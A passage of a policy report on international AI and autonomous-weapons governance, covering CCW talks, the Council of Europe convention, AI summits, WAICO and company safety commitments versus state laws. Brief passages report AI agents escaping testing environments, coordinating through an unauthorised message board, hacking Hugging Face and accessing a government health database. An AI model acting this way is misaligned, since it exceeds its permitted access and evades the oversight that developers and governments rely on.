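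Those outsiders then supported a milder protocol in the CCW. The draft considered in November 2011 would have outlawed cluster munitions made before 1980, allowed many newer ones that met a technical standard and given states up to 12 years to get rid of some of the others. The United States argued that it would bind the countries holding 85–90% of the world's stockpiles, none of which seemed likely to join the stricter treaty. Several members of the stricter treaty were willing to accept the draft, but about fifty countries opposed it and could block it because the CCW needs consensus. The Red Cross and campaigners backed them, objecting that states had never before adopted a rule on the conduct of war weaker than one already in force. The protocol might also have made newer cluster munitions respectable again.

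Cluster munitions are the clearest case of states turning down a weak agreement to protect a strong one, and the results are mixed. Disapproval of the weapon had some effect outside the countries that joined the stronger treaty. Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them. But in 2017 the Pentagon dropped a 2008 policy of ending its use of the less reliable types by the end of 2018, which it could do because no treaty bound it to that policy. Russia has used cluster munitions widely in Ukraine, Ukraine has used them too, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. The weaker agreement might have restrained some of this, but governments at war might have ignored it, and it would have permitted some of the weapons they fired because it allowed newer types.

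The refusal made sense if the large military powers might eventually have joined the strict treaty, or if a weaker text would have tempted the treaty's members to leave. Those powers have not joined. It is harder to judge whether members would have left, because nobody offered them the weaker text again.

### Autonomous weapons

Since 2014, the CCW's members have discussed autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The members first met informally, then set up a group of government experts, which endorsed eleven non-binding principles in 2019. In 2023 the members told the group to draft elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding, and to report to the review conference in November 2026.

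Pressure for a treaty grew before that conference. Seven countries from several regions proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject at the United Nations.

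The conference began with a Russian objection to the agenda and ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the mandate changed during the last day and a half. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and based some of the account on what delegates said in the corridors.

| Time | What the draft proposed |
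|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument, by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
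| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions |

The conference adopted the last version, which gives the expert group a mandate to write a text in 2027 and 2028. The members will decide only after the drafting whether the text becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). They have not agreed to negotiate a treaty or agreed on any limit.

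Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* had reported a large majority on the other side, although JURIST describes those 98 as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has 128 members. If all 98 belong to it, they make up 77%, more than the two-thirds majority that can tighten limits under the ozone treaty.

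Officials and campaigners described the decision very differently. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called it "a significant step forward" in a statement that Ziegler (2026) reposted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, spoke of a glass "half full or half empty", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Three days later, Secretary-General António Guterres again asked governments to start negotiating a binding instrument, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

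The Swiss view has some merit, because earlier mandates called only for elements of an instrument and this one calls for the instrument itself. But the wording still lets both objectors refuse the text, its legal form or both in 2028. They would object even without the CCW, but the forum gives other governments a reason to wait. Russia and India have told the General Assembly that the subject belongs in the CCW and that a second process would duplicate it. A government that does not want to choose between its allies and a treaty can now say that work is under way until 2028.

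Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules must pursue them elsewhere, as they did with mines. The General Assembly could start talks by majority vote. A treaty made there would probably leave out the United States and Russia, at least at first, and it would suit autonomous weapons less well than the mine ban suited mines. Countries with mined land gained from the mine ban whatever Russia did, but a country that gave up autonomous drones would still face its neighbours' drones. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, decided to leave even the mine treaty because they wanted mines for their own defence.

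## What have governments' institutions for AI required so far?

Governments have founded far more institutions for civilian AI than for autonomous weapons. Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg coded more than a hundred in *The Emerging Regime Complex for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to William Guey and colleagues' summary of the results in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, the institutions are concentrated in Europe, none has authority over the rest, and they differ only weakly in what they do. By Henning and Pratt's reasoning, states gain most from forum shopping in these conditions. But a government has no reason to look for milder rules unless some of the available rules would require something of it.

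Guey and colleagues examined what the institutions are for. In June 2026 they coded fifteen instruments and bodies, scoring how strongly each founding text emphasises certain principles (0, 0.5 or 1). They combined five of these scores into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Scores range from −2, for a text concerned only with rights and safety, to +3. The European Union's AI Act scored −2, the Council of Europe's AI convention −1.5, the UN's new bodies 0, and China's proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) +2. Bodies that admit only countries with shared values tended to emphasise rights and safety. No established body was both open to every state and strongly focused on sovereignty and development, and WAICO's founders aimed to fill that gap.

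The index measures emphasis rather than obligation. It also rests on the researchers' judgement, since they did not test whether other coders would give the same scores. Of the fifteen, only the EU's AI Act lets officials fine a company, and it is a law within one bloc rather than an agreement among independent states. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics is strictly worded but may require little of governments. All 193 members, including China, adopted it, and it rules out using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. But it is not binding, and governments report on their own progress.

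The main arrangements in late 2026 looked like this.

| Arrangement | Who belongs | What members must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (not in force) | 20 states and the EU have signed; the EU has ratified | Protect rights when public bodies use AI, address risks from companies, report | National overseers and a conference of members |
| Summit declarations | 28 countries and the EU in 2023; 91 countries and organisations in 2026 | Nothing binding | Nobody |
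| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Nothing binding; they share methods and run joint tests | Nobody |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Publish assessments | n/a |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | Nothing binding; they meet once a year | Nobody |
| WAICO | 37 signatories | Pay dues once they are members | A council of members |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Talk, and notify each other of serious incidents | No outside body |

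### A convention that leaves companies to each member

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada among the signatories, but shows only one ratification by October 2026, the EU's, which the Council of Europe announced in May. According to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, the treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from the Council's member states.

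The text adopted by the Council of Europe (2024) requires members to apply its rules on matters such as transparency, privacy and legal remedies to AI used by public authorities and by companies acting for them. For other companies, each member must declare by the time it ratifies whether it will apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the rules, and Ukraine chose other measures.

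The EU, the convention's only ratifier, declared that it would apply the rules to companies by enforcing its AI Act, which it had adopted two years earlier. It therefore promised to do what its own law already required, so the convention has had almost no depth for the EU so far. That could change if a future European Parliament wanted to repeal parts of the AI Act, because the convention, if it had taken effect by then, would limit how far Parliament could go.

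The exclusions matter more for advanced AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company training a frontier model would therefore have few duties under the convention until it released the model. Members need to provide for testing before first use only "where appropriate". They must also assess whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but may conclude that none do.

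Each member appoints its own independent overseers and reports to a conference of members within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it cannot penalise anyone.

The choice over companies was a compromise. The news site Euractiv reported in January 2024 that the United States, which took part as an observer, wanted to exempt companies unless a member opted to include them, while the European Commission wanted them covered. The United States signed the final text but has not ratified it, and every other member can now use the looser option. Negotiators made a similar bargain in the Paris Agreement to bring in the United States, with a similar risk.

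The Council of Europe text lets any member protect people more strictly than it requires. Like the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, it also allows for later instruments on specific issues.

### The summits: from thresholds to pillars

The summits are easier to compare over time because governments have produced a new text at each one. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes the New Delhi summit as the fourth and the first in the Global South.

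| Summit | Who endorsed the text | What it said about dangerous AI | Who declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and gave developers a strong responsibility for testing | No major AI power |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Promised to work out thresholds for severe risk | China |
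| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Listed safety among several aims, with no thresholds | US and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations at the close, later 91 | Made secure and trusted AI one of seven voluntary pillars | No major AI power |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* left most of the work to companies, encouraging developers to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The summit's more lasting results were outside the declaration. Ministers told the UK Parliament that Britain had launched the world's first AI safety institute and commissioned a report on the state of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

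The Seoul summit came closest to setting a limit. Ministers promised to identify the point at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to prepare proposals before the next summit. Their examples included models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight. They did not say what would happen if a model crossed such a threshold, but agreeing on one would at least have given later negotiators a basis for a rule.

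The Paris AI summit set no requirements. Its main statement concerned inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States and Britain, which had done most to start the summit process, refused to sign it. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security.

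A year later, the United States, China, the EU and Britain all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) describes pillars on sharing AI resources, economic growth, science and training, as well as secure systems. The preamble, which NewsX reprinted, begins with the idea that humanity should share AI's benefits. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* calls the declaration's principles voluntary. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* notes an emphasis on national sovereignty and gives a later count of 91 endorsers.

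Safety commitments grew between Bletchley and Seoul and then shrank, while the number of endorsers roughly tripled. Wider membership probably wasn't the main reason they shrank. The largest change between Seoul and Paris was the American election. If the United States had still wanted thresholds in 2025, it could have pursued them with the other countries that had promised them in Seoul. The hosts also chose the agenda, and France and India were both more interested than Britain in investment and access to AI.

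Guey and colleagues scored Seoul as less focused on rights and safety than Bletchley (−0.5 against −1), which seems to contradict this account. But they coded the leaders' declaration from the first day, which put innovation and inclusion beside safety. Ministers made the promise about thresholds in a separate statement the next day. Even if they had coded that statement, the index would not have distinguished between warning of a danger and promising to define it.

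### Institutes that test and a UN that talks

The network of AI safety institutes grew out of the AI summit in Seoul. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members compare testing methods and have run joint tests on models. The network cannot demand access to a model or stop a release, so each institute's access depends on its own country's law and on arrangements with companies.

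This network is the narrowest of the fifteen arrangements in Guey and colleagues' coding, and China is not a member. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, and the network dropped "safety" from its name in December. The new names reflect a change in political emphasis, but they are weaker evidence that the work changed, because both institutes kept testing models for dangerous capabilities.

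Experts at the UN also lack power but represent far more countries. In August 2025 the General Assembly set out the terms of an international scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and assess evidence without prescribing policy. In February 2026 the United States was one of two countries to vote against their appointment.

In September the panel described how a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports this, and adds that Australia's prime minister disclosed another incident the same month, in which an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health database. A published account like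 the panel's can give governments a common set of facts, but it does not oblige the company to report any future escape or give the panel the right to investigate it.

The Global Dialogue held its first session, a two-day meeting in Geneva, in July 2026 after months of consultations. Its co-chairs published an 18-page summary in September. Delegates will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, when the next co-chairs are expected to seek "common understandings". The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that universal membership gives the Dialogue legitimacy but also makes it hard to agree on more than its least ambitious members will accept. Protecting children was among the most common themes, which suggests agreement might be easiest there.

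Nobody at the UN is negotiating a general treaty on AI, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. The United States has hardened its position since March 2024, when the General Assembly adopted a US-drafted resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. In September 2026 France convened the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI, including loss of human control. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

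Interest in the subject has nevertheless grown very fast. The Center on International Cooperation notes that 128 of the 194 speakers in that month's general debate raised AI, up from five delegations four years earlier. So far this interest has led to meetings and assessments but no rules.

### China's organisation

China has built the most conventional international organisation of the group. Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more, including Iran and Vietnam, signed two weeks later at ceremonies described in Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The 37 signatories have about two-fifths of the world's population, but China is the only one whose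 companies develop frontier models.

Their agreement covers civilian AI only. It commits the organisation to spreading access to the technology, training officials, matching countries that need AI services with suppliers, and encouraging open-source development. Members will also "align and coordinate" rules and technical standards. The agreement sets no limit on what anyone may build or deploy and provides for no inspections.

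According to Magliveras, WAICO's council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members. If all 37 signatories join and only the minimum of 25 attend, 17 votes could carry a decision. A single member therefore can't block a decision, unlike in the forum on autonomous weapons. Any state may join with the council's approval and may leave with a year's notice. Companies and individuals may donate money if the council agrees. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so WAICO could begin work with very few members.

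In June, WAICO scored 1 out of 5 on Guey and colleagues' measure of formal structure, which gives a point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The agreement signed a month later provides for all five. On paper, WAICO now has more formal structure than the summits or the network of institutes, but it still requires almost nothing of its members in how they handle AI.

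Before the signing, they had also published predictions that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries, set no political test for entry, and share few members with the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded mostly by rich democracies. All three have been right so far. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 signatories, of which only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to the Global Partnership.

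The two camps are connected, though. Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and Kenya helped found the network of safety institutes. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch in Shanghai and said there that every nation needs "a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

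### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China also held direct talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

The United States and China resumed talks in September 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Two days before that report, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. By early October, the Center on International Cooperation was describing the result of the talks as a narrow deal on incidents.

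The value of such a deal depends on what counts as an incident and how soon a government must report it. A government may not know that a company in its country has had an incident unless domestic law requires the company to report it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had asked the Security Council for considerably more. He wanted governments to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify each other's promises and a global alert system.

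Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, which would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found that no written statement released after the talks included this promise, which makes it easier for either side to deny or reinterpret.

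### Have the institutions changed one another's standards?

In a few documented cases, one body has borrowed from another. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, revised its definition of an AI system in 2023. The Council of Europe adopted nearly the same wording for its convention, and the EU's AI Act uses a close variant. Pratt found the same kind of deference in other fields. A shared definition saves companies from working with three different ones, but it doesn't make any rule stricter.

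Scientific assessment also spread to a wider group. The Bletchley summit commissioned its report from a panel led by Bengio, and the UN later created its own panel, which Bengio has co-chaired. The first panel probably made the second easier to imagine and staff, but may not have led to its creation, since the UN's advisers had been considering such a panel anyway.

No comparable case exists for a binding safety rule. The Seoul ministers' promise of thresholds was the most obvious candidate for another body to adopt, but neither the Paris nor the New Delhi text included it. The EU's AI Act is stricter than the convention, but the EU adopted it first.

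There is equally little evidence of states escaping to looser rules. Georgia is the only country to have signed both the Council of Europe convention and the agreement for WAICO, a Chinese initiative. It signed the convention on its opening day in 2024 and joined WAICO in July 2026. Georgia has not ratified the convention, but neither have the 19 other states that signed it, and nothing in WAICO's agreement stops Georgia from ratifying it. Most of WAICO's signatories had no binding international obligations on AI to escape from.

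In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 predicts that WAICO will make state control of information look normal through training, technical standards and networks of officials. Veronika Blablová, a CEIAS researcher, doubts that documents will matter much. Blablová thinks WAICO mostly packages help China already gave individual countries, and that Chinese standards may spread along with Chinese models and infrastructure.

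Blablová's account fits the agreement's text better, since most of WAICO's functions concern supply and training. But cheap Chinese open-weight models were spreading before WAICO existed, so even if its members adopt Chinese standards, WAICO may have contributed little to that choice. It could also raise standards. The safeguards on some leading Chinese models are easier to bypass than those on Western models, and Blablová suggests that WAICO could encourage more rigorous testing.

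Guey and colleagues expect WAICO to work mainly as a caucus, in which developing countries agree on a position and take it to larger forums. An early sign consistent with this came in September, when Pakistan, a founding member, warned at the Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a criticism of American controls on chip exports. But Pakistan had its own reasons to object to those controls and might have made the same speech without WAICO.

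## Have AI companies' voluntary commitments led to law or replaced it?

Governments have not agreed on an international limit for dangerous AI models, but some of what companies promised has become law. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI developers agreed to publish plans for managing severe risks. By the summer of 2026, the EU and three American states had laws requiring such plans. Optimists would say the promises led to these laws, while sceptics would say they kept the legal requirements weak.

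### What the companies promised

In the Seoul text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. Each framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. Companies could revise their approach if they publicly explained why. The text assigned nobody to check compliance and set no penalty for violations.

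The first companies to sign came from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu. Four more joined later.

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including commitments to test models and protect them from theft. The companies said they intended to follow these until regulations on the same issues came into force, so on paper the commitments were not meant to replace law.

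The G7 published the other set that October, through talks known as the Hiroshima process. Its code of conduct lists eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, including testing models before release and reporting on their limitations. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting scheme for the code, in which developers answer a standard questionnaire and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round. The scheme makes companies easier to compare, but participation is voluntary and companies describe their own conduct.

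### Whether they delivered

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a safety framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had proposed such frameworks in 2023. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other eight signatories. Six had published nothing of the kind, while IBM and Samsung had published documents on other aspects of AI governance or safety. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. One of them, Zhipu, later released GLM-5.3, which has strong hacking abilities.

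The commitments still seem to have changed what some companies did. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered only three frameworks. Several large companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published their frameworks in the days before the Paris deadline. A few of the twelve companies would probably have published one anyway, since the first framework came out in September 2023, before the commitments were made.

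Many of the frameworks promise little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, which makes it hard to tell later whether they broke a promise. Several measured their risks relative to what competitors had already released, so one company's lower standard could lower the others'. Some weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification.

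These scores measure documents rather than conduct, and a young industry will compare poorly with aviation. But a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Some frameworks also lack elements specified in the Seoul text. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks, and conditions for halting a release in only nine.

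Companies' record on the White House commitments is better but uneven. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each of 16 companies had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

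A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences. The companies also had not promised to publish most of this information. That is a weakness in the commitments, because without disclosure nobody can tell a careful company from a careless one. Nobody can tell, either, whether a company that scored well did anything it would not have done anyway.

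The strictest Seoul promise, to withhold models that pose unacceptable risks, has been tested at least once. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, a decision that *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes as consistent with the pledge. The study also notes that no authority could have compelled the decision and that another company might have decided differently.

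### What became law

All four laws require developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework, and each adds duties that the Seoul text lacked. The table draws mainly on a comparison by METR (2026).

| Law | Shared with the Seoul promises | Added by the law | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Safety framework, risk thresholds, security for model weights | A report to the regulator before a model's release; incident reports in 2 to 15 days; outside evaluators, with exceptions; fines | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
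| California's SB 53 | Published framework | Incident reports in 15 days; protection for whistleblowers; fines | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published framework, in more detail | Incident reports in 72 hours; fines | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Published framework, from 2028 | Incident reports in 72 hours; protection for whistleblowers; fines; yearly independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |

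The EU's AI Act sets four broad legal duties for companies with the most capable general-purpose models: they must evaluate the models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary Code of Practice describes in detail how a company can comply. Meta declined to sign the code, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

These rules arrived slowly. The code was due in May 2025 and came out that July, three weeks before the duties took effect. The EU's AI Office could not enforce them until a year later, and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but left the duties for general-purpose models in place.

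The EU code goes furthest beyond voluntary practice in what it requires companies to give the regulator. Before releasing a model, a company must send the AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. It must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find qualified experts. The requirement for outside evaluation was one of the most disputed parts of the code. Companies said it went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the code, insisted that they should not "grade their own homework".

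California's law relies more on publicity. It applies fully to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's usual threshold. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires such a company to publish its framework and comply with it. The state can fine it up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue, whereas the EU can fine the same company up to 3%, or $300 million.

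None of the three state laws directly forbids a company to release a model whose risks it cannot control, although the Seoul signatories had promised not to release such models. An early version of New York's bill contained this ban, but legislators removed it. In California, the promise binds a company only if the company wrote it into its own framework, which it can change if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

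The law works like pledge and review, with a fine for breaking the pledge. This makes a vague promise safer for a company than a precise one, so the law could encourage companies to promise less. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened commitments before the law took effect, so it cannot be the only reason. They also note that it remains legally unclear what counts as breaking a framework.

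Illinois deals with part of this problem by requiring each large developer, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor checks whether the company wrote its framework, followed it and published its risk assessments. Nobody has to judge whether the models are safe, so a company could pass by following a weak framework.

### Law at the level companies had accepted

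Good evidence supports the sceptical reading. CSIS compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that those mirroring industry practice had passed, while the most demanding had failed. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on the owners of large computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong opposition from technology companies.

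Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, returned with the milder SB 53. His office's press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, describes SB 53 as a bill that "codifies these voluntary commitments". Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. They also dropped a plan to give the attorney general power over the law's definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to industry lobbying.

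New York's bill then became more like California's, losing its ban on releasing high-risk models and its provisions for outside evaluations and whistleblower protection. CSIS suggests this may reflect a "lock-in effect", because once California had settled on a level of regulation that companies would accept, other states quickly moved to it. Similarly, an existing treaty text becomes the baseline for later talks.

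Still, lock-in does not explain everything that happened. New York set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days. Illinois adopted the 72-hour deadline and added the audits that the other two states had rejected. California's standard therefore did not prevent other states from going further, at least where legislators wanted stricter rules and could point to a working law elsewhere.

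The laws probably also required something new of companies. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that the state's chamber of commerce and two technology trade groups opposed SB 53. They may have objected to any regulation on principle, but a law that only repeated what their members already did would hardly have been worth opposing. The laws also cover companies that had not met their voluntary commitments. The French developer Mistral was among the Seoul signatories that had not published a framework. It has since signed the EU's code, which requires one for any model powerful enough to fall under the safety rules.

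Companies that had already adopted safety practices had a reason to support a law requiring them. Anthropic supported SB 53, saying it would put in place standards the company already followed. In a statement quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Anthropic argued that without the law, developers could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety programmes to compete. Like the chemical firms that had replacements for CFCs, Anthropic stood to gain if its rivals had to bear the same costs.

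### Promises as a reason not to legislate

Some governments and companies have offered voluntary measures as an alternative to law. In November 2023, weeks after the G7 published its code, France, Germany and Italy proposed that the EU regulate the models underlying AI products through codes of conduct, without penalties at first. The EU's AI Act does have binding duties and fines, but Chatham House, a London research institute, concludes that France and Germany succeeded in weakening the requirements. The three governments' stated concern was competitiveness, so they might have fought the rules just as hard if no voluntary code had existed.

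Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit with South Korea, is a clearer case of promises without legislation. When a reporter asked whether the government would make the commitments mandatory, officials replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The Labour government elected that summer pledged to regulate AI, but has focused on attracting American investment. South Korea, by contrast, passed an AI law seven months after the summit.

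In August 2025, OpenAI urged Governor Newsom to treat AI developers as complying with California law if they signed the EU's code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). The EU's code is backed by a binding law, but a federal agreement of this kind is voluntary, so OpenAI was partly asking California to accept a voluntary commitment in place of compliance with its own rules. The final text of California's SB 53 lets a federal standard replace only the state's rules on reporting incidents, and only if that standard is at least as strict.

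The federal government also chose a voluntary scheme after considering something stronger. After Anthropic restricted Mythos, a senior White House adviser said the administration was studying an order that would let companies release such models only after proving them safe. CSIS reports that the order issued in June 2026 only invited companies to give the government early access. Existing testing agreements made this easy to arrange, but the administration had opposed AI regulation from the start and probably did not need the agreements to justify a voluntary scheme.

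When the companies signed at Seoul, Bengio welcomed the commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", as Tech Monitor reported. California's legislators later used the voluntary record as an argument for regulation. They wrote in the findings at the start of SB 53 that major developers already publish frameworks, but that "not all developers" report consistently or sufficiently. This is the most direct evidence that voluntary commitments led to law, because the legislators named both the practice they were copying and the failing they wanted to correct. In the experiments on voluntary programmes, by contrast, a modest effort by industry often reduced support for strict rules.

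### What set the law in motion

Lawmakers were seeking binding rules before companies made most of their voluntary commitments, although the order of events suggests that law followed the promises. The European Parliament voted for duties on AI models in June 2023, a month before the first White House commitments. EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day that Britain and South Korea announced the Seoul commitments. The Seoul commitments could therefore have influenced the EU code of practice written afterwards, but not the EU's decision to legislate. In California, state senator Scott Wiener had introduced the AI safety bill SB 1047 three months before the Seoul summit.

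Some of the same people were also involved in both the promises and the laws. Bengio supported SB 1047 and then helped write the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani, who helped score the White House commitments, worked on both the code and the expert report that preceded SB 53. CSIS concludes that the rules evolved together, with companies and experts carrying ideas between them. If so, the frameworks might have entered the law even without a summit.

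The same companies made the same promises to everyone, yet the EU, California, New York and Illinois passed laws while the UK and the US federal government did not. Local politics must explain most of that difference. The commitments evidently weren't enough to produce a law or to stop one. They had more influence on what the laws required, because they gave legislators a tested requirement that companies found hard to call impossible.

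A failure then did more to raise the standard than another round of promises. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the incident fell outside the reporting rules in California's SB 53. The law makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or injury, though a separate rule covers models that deceive their developers in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener called the omission a mistake.

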